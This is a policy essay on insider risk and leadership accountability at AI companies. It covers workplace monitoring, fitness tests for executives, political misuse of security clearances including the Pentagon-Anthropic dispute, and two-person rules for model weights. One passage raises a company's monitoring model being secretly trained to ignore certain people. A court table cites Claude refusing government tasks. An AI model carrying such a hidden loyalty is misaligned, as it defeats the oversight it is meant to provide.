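A worried employee could show some of the same warning signs as a dangerous one. Flynt's simulation includes a disgruntled worker whose chat messages turn passive-aggressive, who reads other departments' work tickets and who is active at odd hours. A safety researcher who thought her company was hiding a bad test result might do all of these things. The simulation's malicious insider, by contrast, deliberately keeps his messages neutral. A company that monitored the tone of messages could therefore flag employees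 who were critical of it and fail to notice one who was stealing from it.

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns, but not systems that judge mood from the content of written messages. A detector that searches chat for resentment may therefore fall outside the ban. It may still count as high-risk under the act, and European data protection law restricts important decisions that software makes alone. American employers have much more freedom to monitor company devices, although labor law protects many employees who discuss their working conditions with each other.

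### Who controls the monitoring system

Whoever controls a monitoring system can find out who is talking to the board, a regulator or a journalist. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration began secretly monitoring the computers of scientists who had complained, including to Congress, that the agency was approving unsafe medical devices. The software took screenshots and captured emails, including some to congressional staff and lawyers. The agency said it was looking for leaks of companies' confidential information. An inspector general later found that the agency's concern was reasonable, but that it should have considered the legal limits on such monitoring before starting.

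Leaders can use the same methods against colleagues of equal rank. Hewlett-Packard's chair, Patricia Dunn, ordered an inquiry into leaks from the board. The inquiry was easy to justify because the leaks were real, but investigators obtained the private phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them. Dunn resigned after this became public in 2006, and a court later dismissed the criminal charges against her.

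AI makes this kind of abuse easier. An executive who wanted to read everyone's messages once needed many investigators, any of whom might have refused or told others. A language model can do the reading overnight. At a company in open conflict with some of its safety staff, as OpenAI was in October 2026 after firing three researchers, employees have reason to ask who can search their messages and why.

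The same system may be nearly useless against a chief executive, who has no real peer group to provide a baseline and mostly acts by giving orders, which may leave no log. Alerts about them may go to a security chief whom they can dismiss. If the company trains its own monitoring model, somebody could train it to ignore certain people, a small version of the secret loyalty that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

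The analysts need watching too. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general reported 12 cases over the previous decade in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. In several of these cases, staff had looked up partners or former partners.

### Limiting the monitors

Defenders of monitoring reply that these are reasons to divide control of the system rather than abandon it, since without monitoring a thief could copy files unnoticed. For instance, an analyst could see an alert under a code number and learn the person's name only if someone in another department agreed that the evidence justified it. This gives some protection against an analyst with a personal grudge, although in a small team the details of the work may reveal who the person is.

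Alerts about executives could go directly to a board committee or an outside reviewer. The reviewer could test this by simulating misuse from an executive's account and checking whether the alert arrives. The test would have to be unannounced, because an executive who knew the date could make sure the alerts worked that day.

Outside reviewers could also examine how the company uses the system. They would need a contract that executives could not cancel and full access to the company's record of every search, which its own staff must not be able to alter. Suppose the employees who raised safety concerns in the past year were 2 percent of staff but 20 percent of the people investigated. The company should have to explain that gap, though it would not prove retaliation, since some of those employees might have broken real rules.

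In Germany, a company whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior. The council could insist that the company never use the system to look for complaints, but it might also delay a safeguard that the company needs quickly.

The simplest way to reduce most of these problems is to monitor less. A company could watch only the systems that hold model weights and training data, and leave ordinary messages alone. If 20 people could move the weights, a detector with the 3.39 percent error rate would raise less than one false alert a day. The same rule could apply to everyone, so a chief executive who opened the weights would set off the same alert as an engineer. Monitoring this narrow would miss a recorder in a meeting room or an improper order given in person, so the company would still depend on locked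 doors and colleagues willing to speak up.

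## Fitness tests for bank directors, casino licensees and broadcast owners

A chief executive may be able to dismiss the people who run a company's monitoring system, but cannot dismiss a regulator. In banking, gambling and broadcasting, regulators use fit-and-proper tests to decide whether someone may own or run a licensed business. Fitness roughly means competence, and propriety means honesty and integrity, so a skilled banker who lies to regulators is fit but not proper.

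A fitness test decides whether someone may hold power over a business, even one they founded, so it applies to owners, directors and chief executives. Applicants usually have to satisfy the regulator that they are fit, and if it later decides they aren't, it can make them leave their position or sell their shares. Officials can also withdraw a security clearance, but that only ends the person's access to government secrets and doesn't force them to sell shares.

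| Regime | Who has to pass | What the regulator considers | Strongest sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large euro-area banks | Directors, some senior managers, major shareholders | Reputation, experience, conflicts of interest, independence of mind, available time | Removal from the board, blocked purchase of shares |
| British banks | Directors, senior managers, major shareholders | Honesty, competence, financial soundness | Ban from the industry, unlimited fine |
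| Nevada and New Jersey casinos | Owners, executives, large shareholders | Character, honesty, associates, sources of money | Loss of license, forced sale |
| Australian casinos | The operator and its close associates | Reputation, integrity, finances, associates | Loss of license |
| British broadcasters | The license holder, judged partly by who controls it | Conduct, with no list of criteria in the law | Loss of license |
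| US broadcasters | License holders and anyone taking control of one | Citizenship, character, finances, technical ability | Loss of license |

### Banks and the chairman who interviewed well

The European Union's rules have the most detailed criteria. The *Draft Joint Guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2026), from the EU's banking and markets authorities (EBA and ESMA), require every bank director to have independence of mind, which includes challenging executives and resisting groupthink. Assessors judge this partly from the director's past behavior. They must also consider convictions, current investigations, the reasons for any dismissal from a position of trust, and any evidence that the person has not been open with regulators. The guidelines presume that a director is honest unless there are objective grounds to think otherwise, which lightens the burden on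 the applicant.

The 2021 guidelines will remain in force until the new ones replace them, according to the EBA (2026). *Consultation Papers on the suitability package* (Bouzemarene and Steinbach-Shmeljov, 2026) gives February 2027 as the target for the final text. At large banks, regulators will also have to assess finance chiefs and the heads of internal control.

The European Central Bank (ECB) applies these rules to the largest euro-area banks. It uses five criteria and can remove a director at any time, according to JD Supra's *European Central Bank Finalizes Guide on Fitness and Propriety Assessments*. In 2025 banks submitted 1,672 cases, and the ECB had concerns in 41 percent of its assessments. It attached conditions or other requirements to about 9 percent of decisions. Banks withdrew 30 applications when a refusal looked likely, so a count of formal refusals would understate the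 test's effect. The most common concerns were about time commitment, experience and conflicts of interest, so the figures don't show that the test is good at detecting dishonesty.

The ECB can also stop people from becoming bank owners. In 2023 it opposed one person's acquisition of a large holding in the German bank M.M. Warburg, according to a judgment published by Lexploria.

Britain's best-known failure is the approval of Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister who became chair of the Co-operative Bank in April 2010. The bank wanted someone who could handle the internal politics of its parent group. Flowers was the "clear winner" in its psychometric tests, according to The Independent's *'Psychometric tests' landed Co-op Bank job for Paul Flowers*. Moore (2014) reports in *Co-op Bank boss Paul Flowers was right choice at the time* that the regulator's three-man panel approved him after a 90-minute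 interview. In 2013 the bank nearly collapsed because it had too little capital.

Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the regulator "should not have permitted" Flowers's appointment as chair of the bank (UK Parliament, *Treasury Committee publishes Project Verde Report*, 2014). Refusing him would have done little harm, since the bank could have chosen someone else, but it might not have saved the bank. The committee blamed the losses mainly on bad lending by the bank and by Britannia, a building society that had merged with it before Flowers became chair. A chair who understood banking might still have discovered the problem sooner.

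The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) banned Flowers from the industry in 2018, almost five years after he left the bank. The FCA cited calls to a premium-rate chat line on his work phone, sexually explicit messages and discussions of drugs on his work email, and a later drug conviction, but not his incompetence.

Since 2016 Britain has had a stricter Senior Managers Regime for banks. Regulators approve people before they take the top posts, and each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can punish that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This makes it harder for executives to claim that a failure was somebody else's job.

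Britain is now loosening parts of the regime. The FCA says rules published in April 2026 cut by about 15 percent the number of less senior roles that firms must certify. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes shorter deadlines for regulators' decisions, and Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* expects fewer posts to need approval in advance. Faster decisions reduce costs for banks but give investigators less time to find what a candidate has left out.

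### Casinos and the operator too large to close

American casino regulators developed strict tests to keep out organized crime. Nevada makes applicants prove they are suitable and pay for the investigation. New Jersey requires "clear and convincing" evidence of good character, a higher standard than applies in most civil cases. Investigators examine bank records, tax returns and business partners, and can scrutinize large shareholders in the same way.

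Australian states also require casino operators and their close associates to be suitable. In February 2021 an inquiry led by the former judge Patricia Bergin found that Crown Resorts was not suitable to run its new casino in Sydney. Criminals had probably laundered money through the bank accounts of Crown subsidiaries, and the company had worked with agents linked to organized crime. James Packer, its largest shareholder, had left the board in 2018 but still received confidential information and influenced decisions.

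The test detected none of this misconduct before it caused harm. In 2018 Victoria's regulator reviewed Crown's Melbourne casino and found the company suitable. Journalists exposed much of the misconduct in 2019, and the inquiries followed.

New South Wales could refuse Crown with little disruption because gambling had not yet started at its Sydney casino. Victoria had a harder choice, since the Melbourne casino was already one of the state's largest employers. A royal commission there also found Crown unsuitable, but recommended letting it operate for two years under a special manager, because closing it would hurt workers and others who had done nothing wrong. Most of the directors left, and Packer sold his 37 percent stake when the investment firm Blackstone bought the company in 2022. Both casinos now operate. The unsuitability findings removed the people in charge without closing the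 business, which is probably the most useful precedent for AI.

### Broadcasters and the difficulty of taking a license away

Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator, must be satisfied that a license holder is fit and proper for as long as it holds the license. In 2011 Ofcom began examining the satellite broadcaster Sky after journalists at the *News of the World* were found to have hacked people's phones. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation owned the newspaper and 39 percent of Sky.

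In September 2012 Ofcom decided that Sky was still fit and proper. It criticized James Murdoch, Rupert's son, for repeatedly falling short of what it expected of a chief executive and chairman in his handling of the hacking scandal. But it did not find that he had deliberately done wrong, and he had already stepped down as Sky's chairman. Ofcom could not have prevented the hacking because newspapers need no license. Its strongest sanction would have taken channels away from millions of Sky customers over misconduct at a different company.

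The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spent more than two decades trying to remove one owner, RKO General, a tire company subsidiary that owned radio and television stations across the country. A competitor challenged RKO's Los Angeles television license in 1965. In 1980 the FCC declared RKO unfit to hold three television licenses, including those in Boston and New York, citing improper business deals, false financial reports and a lack of candor.

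An appeals court upheld only the Boston decision, and only because RKO had not been candid with the FCC about a federal investigation of its parent company. Congress then passed a law that let RKO keep its New York license by moving the station to New Jersey. In 1987 an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold its remaining licenses, but the commission let it sell those stations at a discount. Denying RKO a license threatened viewers much less than closing a casino threatened workers, because another company could have run each station. RKO survived for so long because it could afford years of litigation and Congress helped it.

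### The OpenAI board dispute

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him there. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

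A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in 2024 that trust between Sam Altman and the previous board had broken down, but that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary. Helen Toner, one of the former directors, said later that year that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

More evidence emerged in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. A safety regulator would care about this kind of statement. Murati was under oath and had worked closely with Altman, but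 this is one person's account of one conversation.

The trial did not settle whether it was true, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on his claims (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026) and said that substantial evidence supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman, but the jury never reached that question (Snappr, *Musk v. Altman*). Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled the matter, because the case was about whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a nonprofit.

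The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) describes how a banking regulator used emails to challenge a chief executive's candor. Jes Staley, then head of Barclays, had approved a letter telling the regulator that he was not close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Investigators obtained hundreds of emails, including one in which he called Epstein one of his "most cherished" friends. A tribunal upheld Staley's ban from senior posts and fined him £1.1 million.

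That process took almost six years from the letter to the tribunal's decision, while the OpenAI crisis lasted five days. A regulator would therefore need the power to suspend a chief executive while it investigated, with a replacement already approved to take over. A regulator could also have imposed an industry-wide ban, which OpenAI's board could not, and this would have stopped Microsoft from giving Altman an equivalent post. His staff could still have resigned, but they could not have gone on to do the same work under him. It is uncertain from the public evidence whether a fair regulator would have banned him.

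### A test for AI leaders

No such test exists for AI. The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois place their duties on companies. The state laws cover matters such as safety plans and incident reports, and do not require anyone to check whether a chief executive is honest.

The best-known proposals focus on AI systems too. In 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that a government agency license the most capable models. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* describes Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body to test models for national security threats before release. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for governing the most capable systems.

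A personal test could cover directors, chief executives, heads of safety and security, and anyone with enough votes to appoint or remove them. It would apply only to companies whose models exceeded a set capability level. If five companies each had 20 such people, the regulator would have 100 people to investigate, few enough to examine each one's record closely. The test would not cover officials who direct a government's own AI systems, who would need other checks.

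The criteria should mostly concern conduct that leaves evidence, such as misleading a board, an auditor or a regulator, punishing someone for raising a safety concern, secretly bypassing a required review, or hiding a conflict of interest. Candidates should also know enough to understand a safety report and question it. A personality score would be a poor criterion because candidates can easily fake one.

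The judges would need to be independent of both the companies and the president. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that Congress give an expert board binding authority over key decisions in a government-run project. A fitness panel would need similar legal backing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that outsiders now see models only when the companies allow it, and that most of the expertise is in the private sector. The shortage of expertise matters less for a fitness panel, because investigating a false statement mainly takes lawyers, investigators and the power to demand emails.

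Sanctions could start with conditions, such as requiring another director to attend all meetings with the safety team. More serious findings could lead to suspension, removal, a ban from the industry or the loss of voting rights. If a company's whole leadership failed the fitness test, a special manager could run it, as in Melbourne. The regulator would then not have to choose between tolerating a dishonest leader and shutting down systems that hospitals or power companies rely on.

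### Objections

Integrity is a vague standard, and a regulator could use it to punish people it dislikes. The RKO case supports a narrow definition, since the court upheld only the finding about candor with the regulator. But narrow criteria would miss a leader who tells the truth and follows every rule until he tries to seize control. A broader test probably wouldn't stop him either, because fitness tests can only judge what people have already done.

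Political capture is a more serious risk. A president could ask the panel to approve allies and reject critics, or panel members who depended on the industry for future jobs could approve everyone. Fixed terms, written reasons and appeals to a court would help, although RKO shows how long appeals can take. The government already has a lot of informal power over these companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the restrictions the government placed on Anthropic and OpenAI models in June 2026 as de facto licensing. A test with published criteria might be easier to challenge than informal pressure, but it would also give a hostile government a new way to remove individuals.

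Some founders hold enough votes to choose the board. If the regulator removed only such a founder's title, the founder could appoint a friend and go on giving orders, much as Packer kept his influence at Crown after leaving its board. The test would therefore have to cover voting power. Bank regulators usually examine owners before they buy, but AI founders already own their shares, and forcing them to sell would bring lawsuits over property rights. Suspending their votes would be less drastic and would still protect the company while the courts decided.

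Companies might also move abroad or choose a more lenient regulator. MGM did something like this in 2010. New Jersey investigators had objected to Pansy Ho, its partner in Macau, because of her father's alleged links to organized crime, which he denied. Nevada had already accepted the partnership. MGM kept its Macau business and gave up its share of an Atlantic City casino. New Jersey let it return in 2014. An AI company would find it harder to leave the United States, where it has data centers, customers and staff. A country could also require the leaders of any company selling advanced AI there to pass its test, wherever the company was based. This would work best for a country with a large market, and it would do little about a leader whom a foreign government wanted to protect.

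## Political abuse of loyalty and security vetting

A government can use existing security vetting to get its critics out of sensitive work, without a separate fitness test. Officials who judge loyalty have wide discretion and can keep much of their evidence secret, and losing a clearance often ends a career. American governments have used this power against gay employees, a nuclear scientist, former officials and lawyers. In 2026 the Pentagon used a related power against an AI company.

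### Loyalty to what

Loyalty is a willingness to make personal sacrifices to keep supporting someone or something. What it requires depends on who or what a person is loyal to. Suppose a senior official tells an analyst to use a military AI system to find out which journalists have been talking to the president's critics. If she is loyal to the Constitution, she asks whether the search is lawful and refuses if it isn't. If she is loyal to her office, she asks whether she would do this for any president. If she is loyal to her employer, she might keep quiet to protect the department. If she is loyal to the president himself, she would run the search because he would want it.

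Loyalty to the Constitution, to the national interest and to the president usually leads to the same conduct, so a vetting rule can start testing for a different loyalty without anyone noticing. Federal employees swear to support and defend the Constitution, but vetting rules usually refer to national security or the national interest, and the president's appointees decide what those require. An appointee who thinks the president's program serves the national interest can sincerely treat opposition to it as disloyalty. In May 2025 the government's personnel office told agencies to ask job applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. It later said that answering was optional. Civil servants do have to carry out lawful policies, but this question encourages applicants to show enthusiasm for one president's program.

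### The Lavender Scare

In the late 1940s the US government had good reason to worry about loyalty, because Soviet intelligence had recruited Americans in several federal agencies. President Truman's loyalty order of 1947 let agencies dismiss employees if there were reasonable grounds to think them disloyal. In February 1950, a State Department official told senators that the department had also forced out 91 employees as security risks, most of them gay. A Senate inquiry concluded that gay people were unfit for government work, partly because foreign agents could blackmail them.

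President Eisenhower's Executive Order 10450, of April 1953, extended this approach to the whole civilian government. Agencies could employ someone only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and the order listed "sexual perversion" among the matters to investigate. Agencies no longer had to suspect disloyalty to dismiss someone, and could dismiss even a typist who had never seen a secret if they doubted that she was safe to employ.

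Security officers got names from police records, anonymous tips and earlier suspects. They questioned employees about their sex lives, usually without a lawyer present, and often claimed they already had evidence. They also pressed each person to name others, so one confession could start several new cases. Many people resigned to keep the reason from their families, which is partly why nobody has an exact count. Historians estimate that from 5,000 to tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, including about 1,000 at the State Department.

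Even at the time, there was little evidence for the blackmail argument, though it was plausible because sex between men was a crime across the United States and exposure could ruin someone. The Senate inquiry's main example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who sold secrets to Russia before the First World War. Historians doubt that blackmail was his main motive, because the Russians paid him very well. The inquiry named no American official whom a foreign power had blackmailed over homosexuality. In 1957 a Navy board led by Captain S. H. Crittenden found no sound evidence that gay people as a group were a greater security risk, but the Navy kept the board's report secret until the 1970s.

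Soviet agents did sometimes try to blackmail gay men. In 1957 they photographed the American columnist Joseph Alsop with a man in Moscow, but he refused to cooperate and told American officials. John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, gave in to a similar threat and spied for the Soviets until his arrest in 1962. He was vulnerable because he could have lost his job and gone to prison if exposed. Executive Order 10450 put gay American officials in much the same position, since they would probably be dismissed if they reported a blackmailer to the security office. In 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from refusing a clearance because of sexual orientation alone, which also took away much of a blackmailer's power.

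### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 he opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission, by then chaired by his opponent Lewis Strauss, suspended his clearance in December 1953. The charges covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his communist friends and relatives, most of whom officials had known about for years.

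A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers couldn't see, and the FBI had been passing on what it learned from tapping his phone, including his discussions with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, just before the clearance was due to expire.

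One concern about Oppenheimer was legitimate. He admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about a friend's suggestion of passing information to the Soviet Union. But the board's majority also objected to his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb, on which the government had asked for his advice. The commissioners said they relied on his character and associations, not on his opinions about weapons.

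In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision against Oppenheimer because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance. Her order came 68 years after the hearing and 55 years after his death, too late to reassure the scientists of his time that they could safely give unwelcome advice.

### Why courts seldom intervene

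Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy facility in Washington State that serviced nuclear missile submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance, citing criminal convictions and his failure to disclose some of them, and then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons for the refusal. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one, and whether the Navy had followed the right procedure.

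The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction, and that outsiders lack the expertise to say how much risk an agency should accept. This makes sense in ordinary cases, because betrayal is so rare and hard to predict that a judge could seldom show that an agency was wrong to refuse someone a clearance. But for the same reason, an official with a grudge can present almost any refusal as caution.

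*Egan* leaves some room for judicial review. The Court said that judges should not intervene unless Congress had specifically provided otherwise. Later in 1988, in *Webster v. Doe*, it allowed constitutional claims by a man whom the CIA had dismissed after he disclosed that he was gay. That case concerned a dismissal, however, and the government still argues that courts cannot review the loss of a clearance.

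Dismissals remain easier to challenge. In July 2026 a divided appeals court ruled that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must allow appeals from officers they fired over diversity and accessibility assignments, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The government has asked the full court to review the decision, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

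### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of about 50 former officials, whom he accused of election interference. Nearly all had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In March, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), he ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of others, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and New York's attorney general. The stated reason was that their access was "no longer in the national interest".

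Trump revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials that August, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). The government accused them of politicizing or leaking intelligence, but some had worked on the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. Trump said Biden had set the precedent by stopping Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021.

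A president could reasonably end access to classified information for all former officials, since few of them need it. Singling out critics and opponents is harder to justify as a security measure, and it does more harm when their work depends on a clearance. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief who had vouched for the 2020 election, and to suspend clearances held by his colleagues at the security company SentinelOne. Krebs soon resigned from the company. The order punished people who had merely worked with him and made him a liability to his employer. A government could do the same to a critic at an AI company.

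Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, was also on the March list and sued. In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore his clearance, calling the revocation "retribution" for Zaid's representation of people who complained about the government (Bloomberg Government's *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). The order did not protect the 14 other people on the list (PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*). The government obeyed but left open the possibility of revoking his clearance again for new reasons (Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*).

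In its appeal of the order restoring Mark Zaid's security clearance, the Justice Department argued that the Constitution leaves access to secrets to the executive branch (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, 2026). It went further in May 2026, in a related appeal over executive orders against law firms that several trial judges had struck down in 2025. A government lawyer told the court that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason is race or religion (Foretek, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, 2026). If that is right, no court could stop a president from openly requiring personal loyalty as a condition of access.

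In August 2026 the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, claiming he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave Trump. Kendall denies disclosing classified information and has hired Zaid. Leaking secrets is a proper reason to revoke a clearance, so whether this revocation was proper depends on whether the accusation is true. Outsiders can't judge that unless someone independent examines the evidence.

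### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Department of War made a similar judgment about a whole company, Anthropic. The department's own counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for using its Claude models barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department then demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits.

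On February 27, the day of the department's deadline, Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused the company of "betrayal" and promised a "more patriotic service". These posts treated a refusal to accept the administration's terms as disloyalty to the country. A company can accept the serious argument behind them, that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and still decline to sell its product for a particular use.

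Hegseth then excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain as a security risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each order in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| Issue | Federal trial court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
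| Evidence of risk | Anthropic can't access or change a deployed model, and the department tests each one first | Claude has refused government tasks, and a dispute arose over its use in a military operation |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to reply afterward were enough |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit interpreted a definition that doesn't mention adversaries, and the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deceptive sabotage. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the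 department finds unreasonable becomes a risk. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions about the department's motive from much the same timeline. The D.C. Circuit concluded that Anthropic's refusal, and not its campaigning, had caused the exclusion, because the company had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the department gave it work (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the limits on Claude had also existed for years, and concluded that the public criticism was what had changed (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026)).

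The department made a new demand and the dispute became public within a few months of each other, so the timing alone can't separate their effects. The department's own four-page memo is better evidence. In it, the department said that Anthropic's terms raised the risk and that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" raised it further. Criticism therefore probably played some part, although the department might have excluded the company without it.

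The fear of sabotage is less convincing. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which the court agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason for Hegseth's public order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that he had no authority to issue that order.

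Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once, but an engineer who lost her access for a similar reason probably couldn't manage even one.

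### Safeguards for vetting AI staff, and what they cost

The US government's new security partnerships with AI companies may include help with vetting. If the government gains a say in who works on the most capable models, it could use that power against a safety researcher who criticizes a military contract. Published criteria, written reasons for decisions, an independent appeal and a bar on political questions would each make such abuse harder.

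Published criteria tell staff what counts against them and help a court recognize a reason that isn't on the list. They also help an infiltrator prepare, but the added risk is small because the American clearance guidelines are already public. Publication did not protect gay employees in 1953, because the rule used against them was itself published. The law should therefore also require evidence that each criterion is relevant to security.

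When officials give their reasons in writing, others can check their claims. The Pentagon's memo said that Anthropic might disable its models during a military operation, and the company could have corrected this claim if it had seen the memo first. But written reasons can also expose an informant or show a spy what investigators noticed. A lawyer with a clearance could examine the secret evidence on an engineer's behalf, but Zaid's case shows that a government may try to remove such lawyers. A court, rather than the agency bringing the case, should decide which lawyers qualify.

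An independent appeal is probably the most important safeguard. Oppenheimer received written charges and a hearing, but the commission that accused him also made the final decision. The Pentagon likewise reviewed its own designation of Anthropic and upheld it in June 2026, according to *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026). Congress could create a panel of judges with fixed terms to hear appeals from AI staff. A president might object that the panel interfered with his control of secrets, as the Justice Department argues about clearances. That objection is weaker for AI staff, because most model weights belong to private companies and are not classified.

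Some of the people who win their appeals will be dangerous. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, 1,606 people failed the test, eight of them spies. If an appeals panel reinstated half of them at random, it would return about 799 loyal people and four spies to their jobs. An agency might accept that for ordinary posts, but four spies with access to model weights could do enormous damage. The government could keep people away from the weights during an appeal, provided they kept their pay and the panel had to decide within, say, 60 days.

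A ban on political questions would stop investigators from asking about party membership, votes, donations, views on AI regulation or lawful criticism of the government. Clinton's 1995 order on access to secrets bars discrimination by race, religion, sexual orientation and several other traits, but it does not list political opinion. The ban would deprive investigators of some useful evidence, because some spies, like Ana Montes, act from political conviction. But many loyal Americans shared her opposition to American policy in Latin America, and investigators could still have asked her about contacts with Cuban officials.

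An official could still use a permitted reason as a pretext, for instance by citing a critic's trip to China while ignoring similar trips by her colleagues. To detect this, the appeal panel would need to see how the agency had treated comparable people. It would also need the power to review informal advice. If an agency informally tells a company that it has concerns about an engineer, the company may dismiss her to protect its contracts, and she may have no official decision to appeal. The law could treat such advice as a decision, with reasons and a right of appeal, and forbid the government from punishing the company for keeping her on while the panel considers her case.

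## Two-person rules and separation of duties

Even fair vetting will let some dangerous people through. An organization can limit what those people do by requiring more than one person for a dangerous act, without judging anyone's loyalty first. Suppose an AI company wants to stop any one employee from copying its model weights. It could divide the power in four ways:

- Under a two-person rule, two authorized people must take part in the act, usually in the same room, so that each can watch the other and intervene.
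- Under dual authorization, a computer carries out a command only after two people approve it. They can be in different cities, and neither may see what happens next.
- Separation of duties gives the steps of a process to different people. One engineer might request a copy, a second make it and a third check where it went.
- In a threshold scheme, any *m* of *n* key-holders can act together. If the company has five key-holders and a threshold of three, any three of them can unlock the weights but no two can.

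Organizations often use the first two terms interchangeably, but physical presence matters. An approver at a screen sees only what the request describes, while someone in the room can see a colleague plug in a second drive.

Threshold schemes can rely on mathematics instead of locks. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number among a group of any size. For a threshold of two, the secret is the point where a sloping line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Someone with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere, but any two people can combine their points to find the line and therefore the secret. For a threshold of *m*, the line becomes a curve that takes *m* points to fix. The scheme still works if some key-holders are ill or lose their shares,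 but someone could copy the secret once the group reassembles it. Newer methods let key-holders use a key jointly without assembling it.

### Missile crews and model weights

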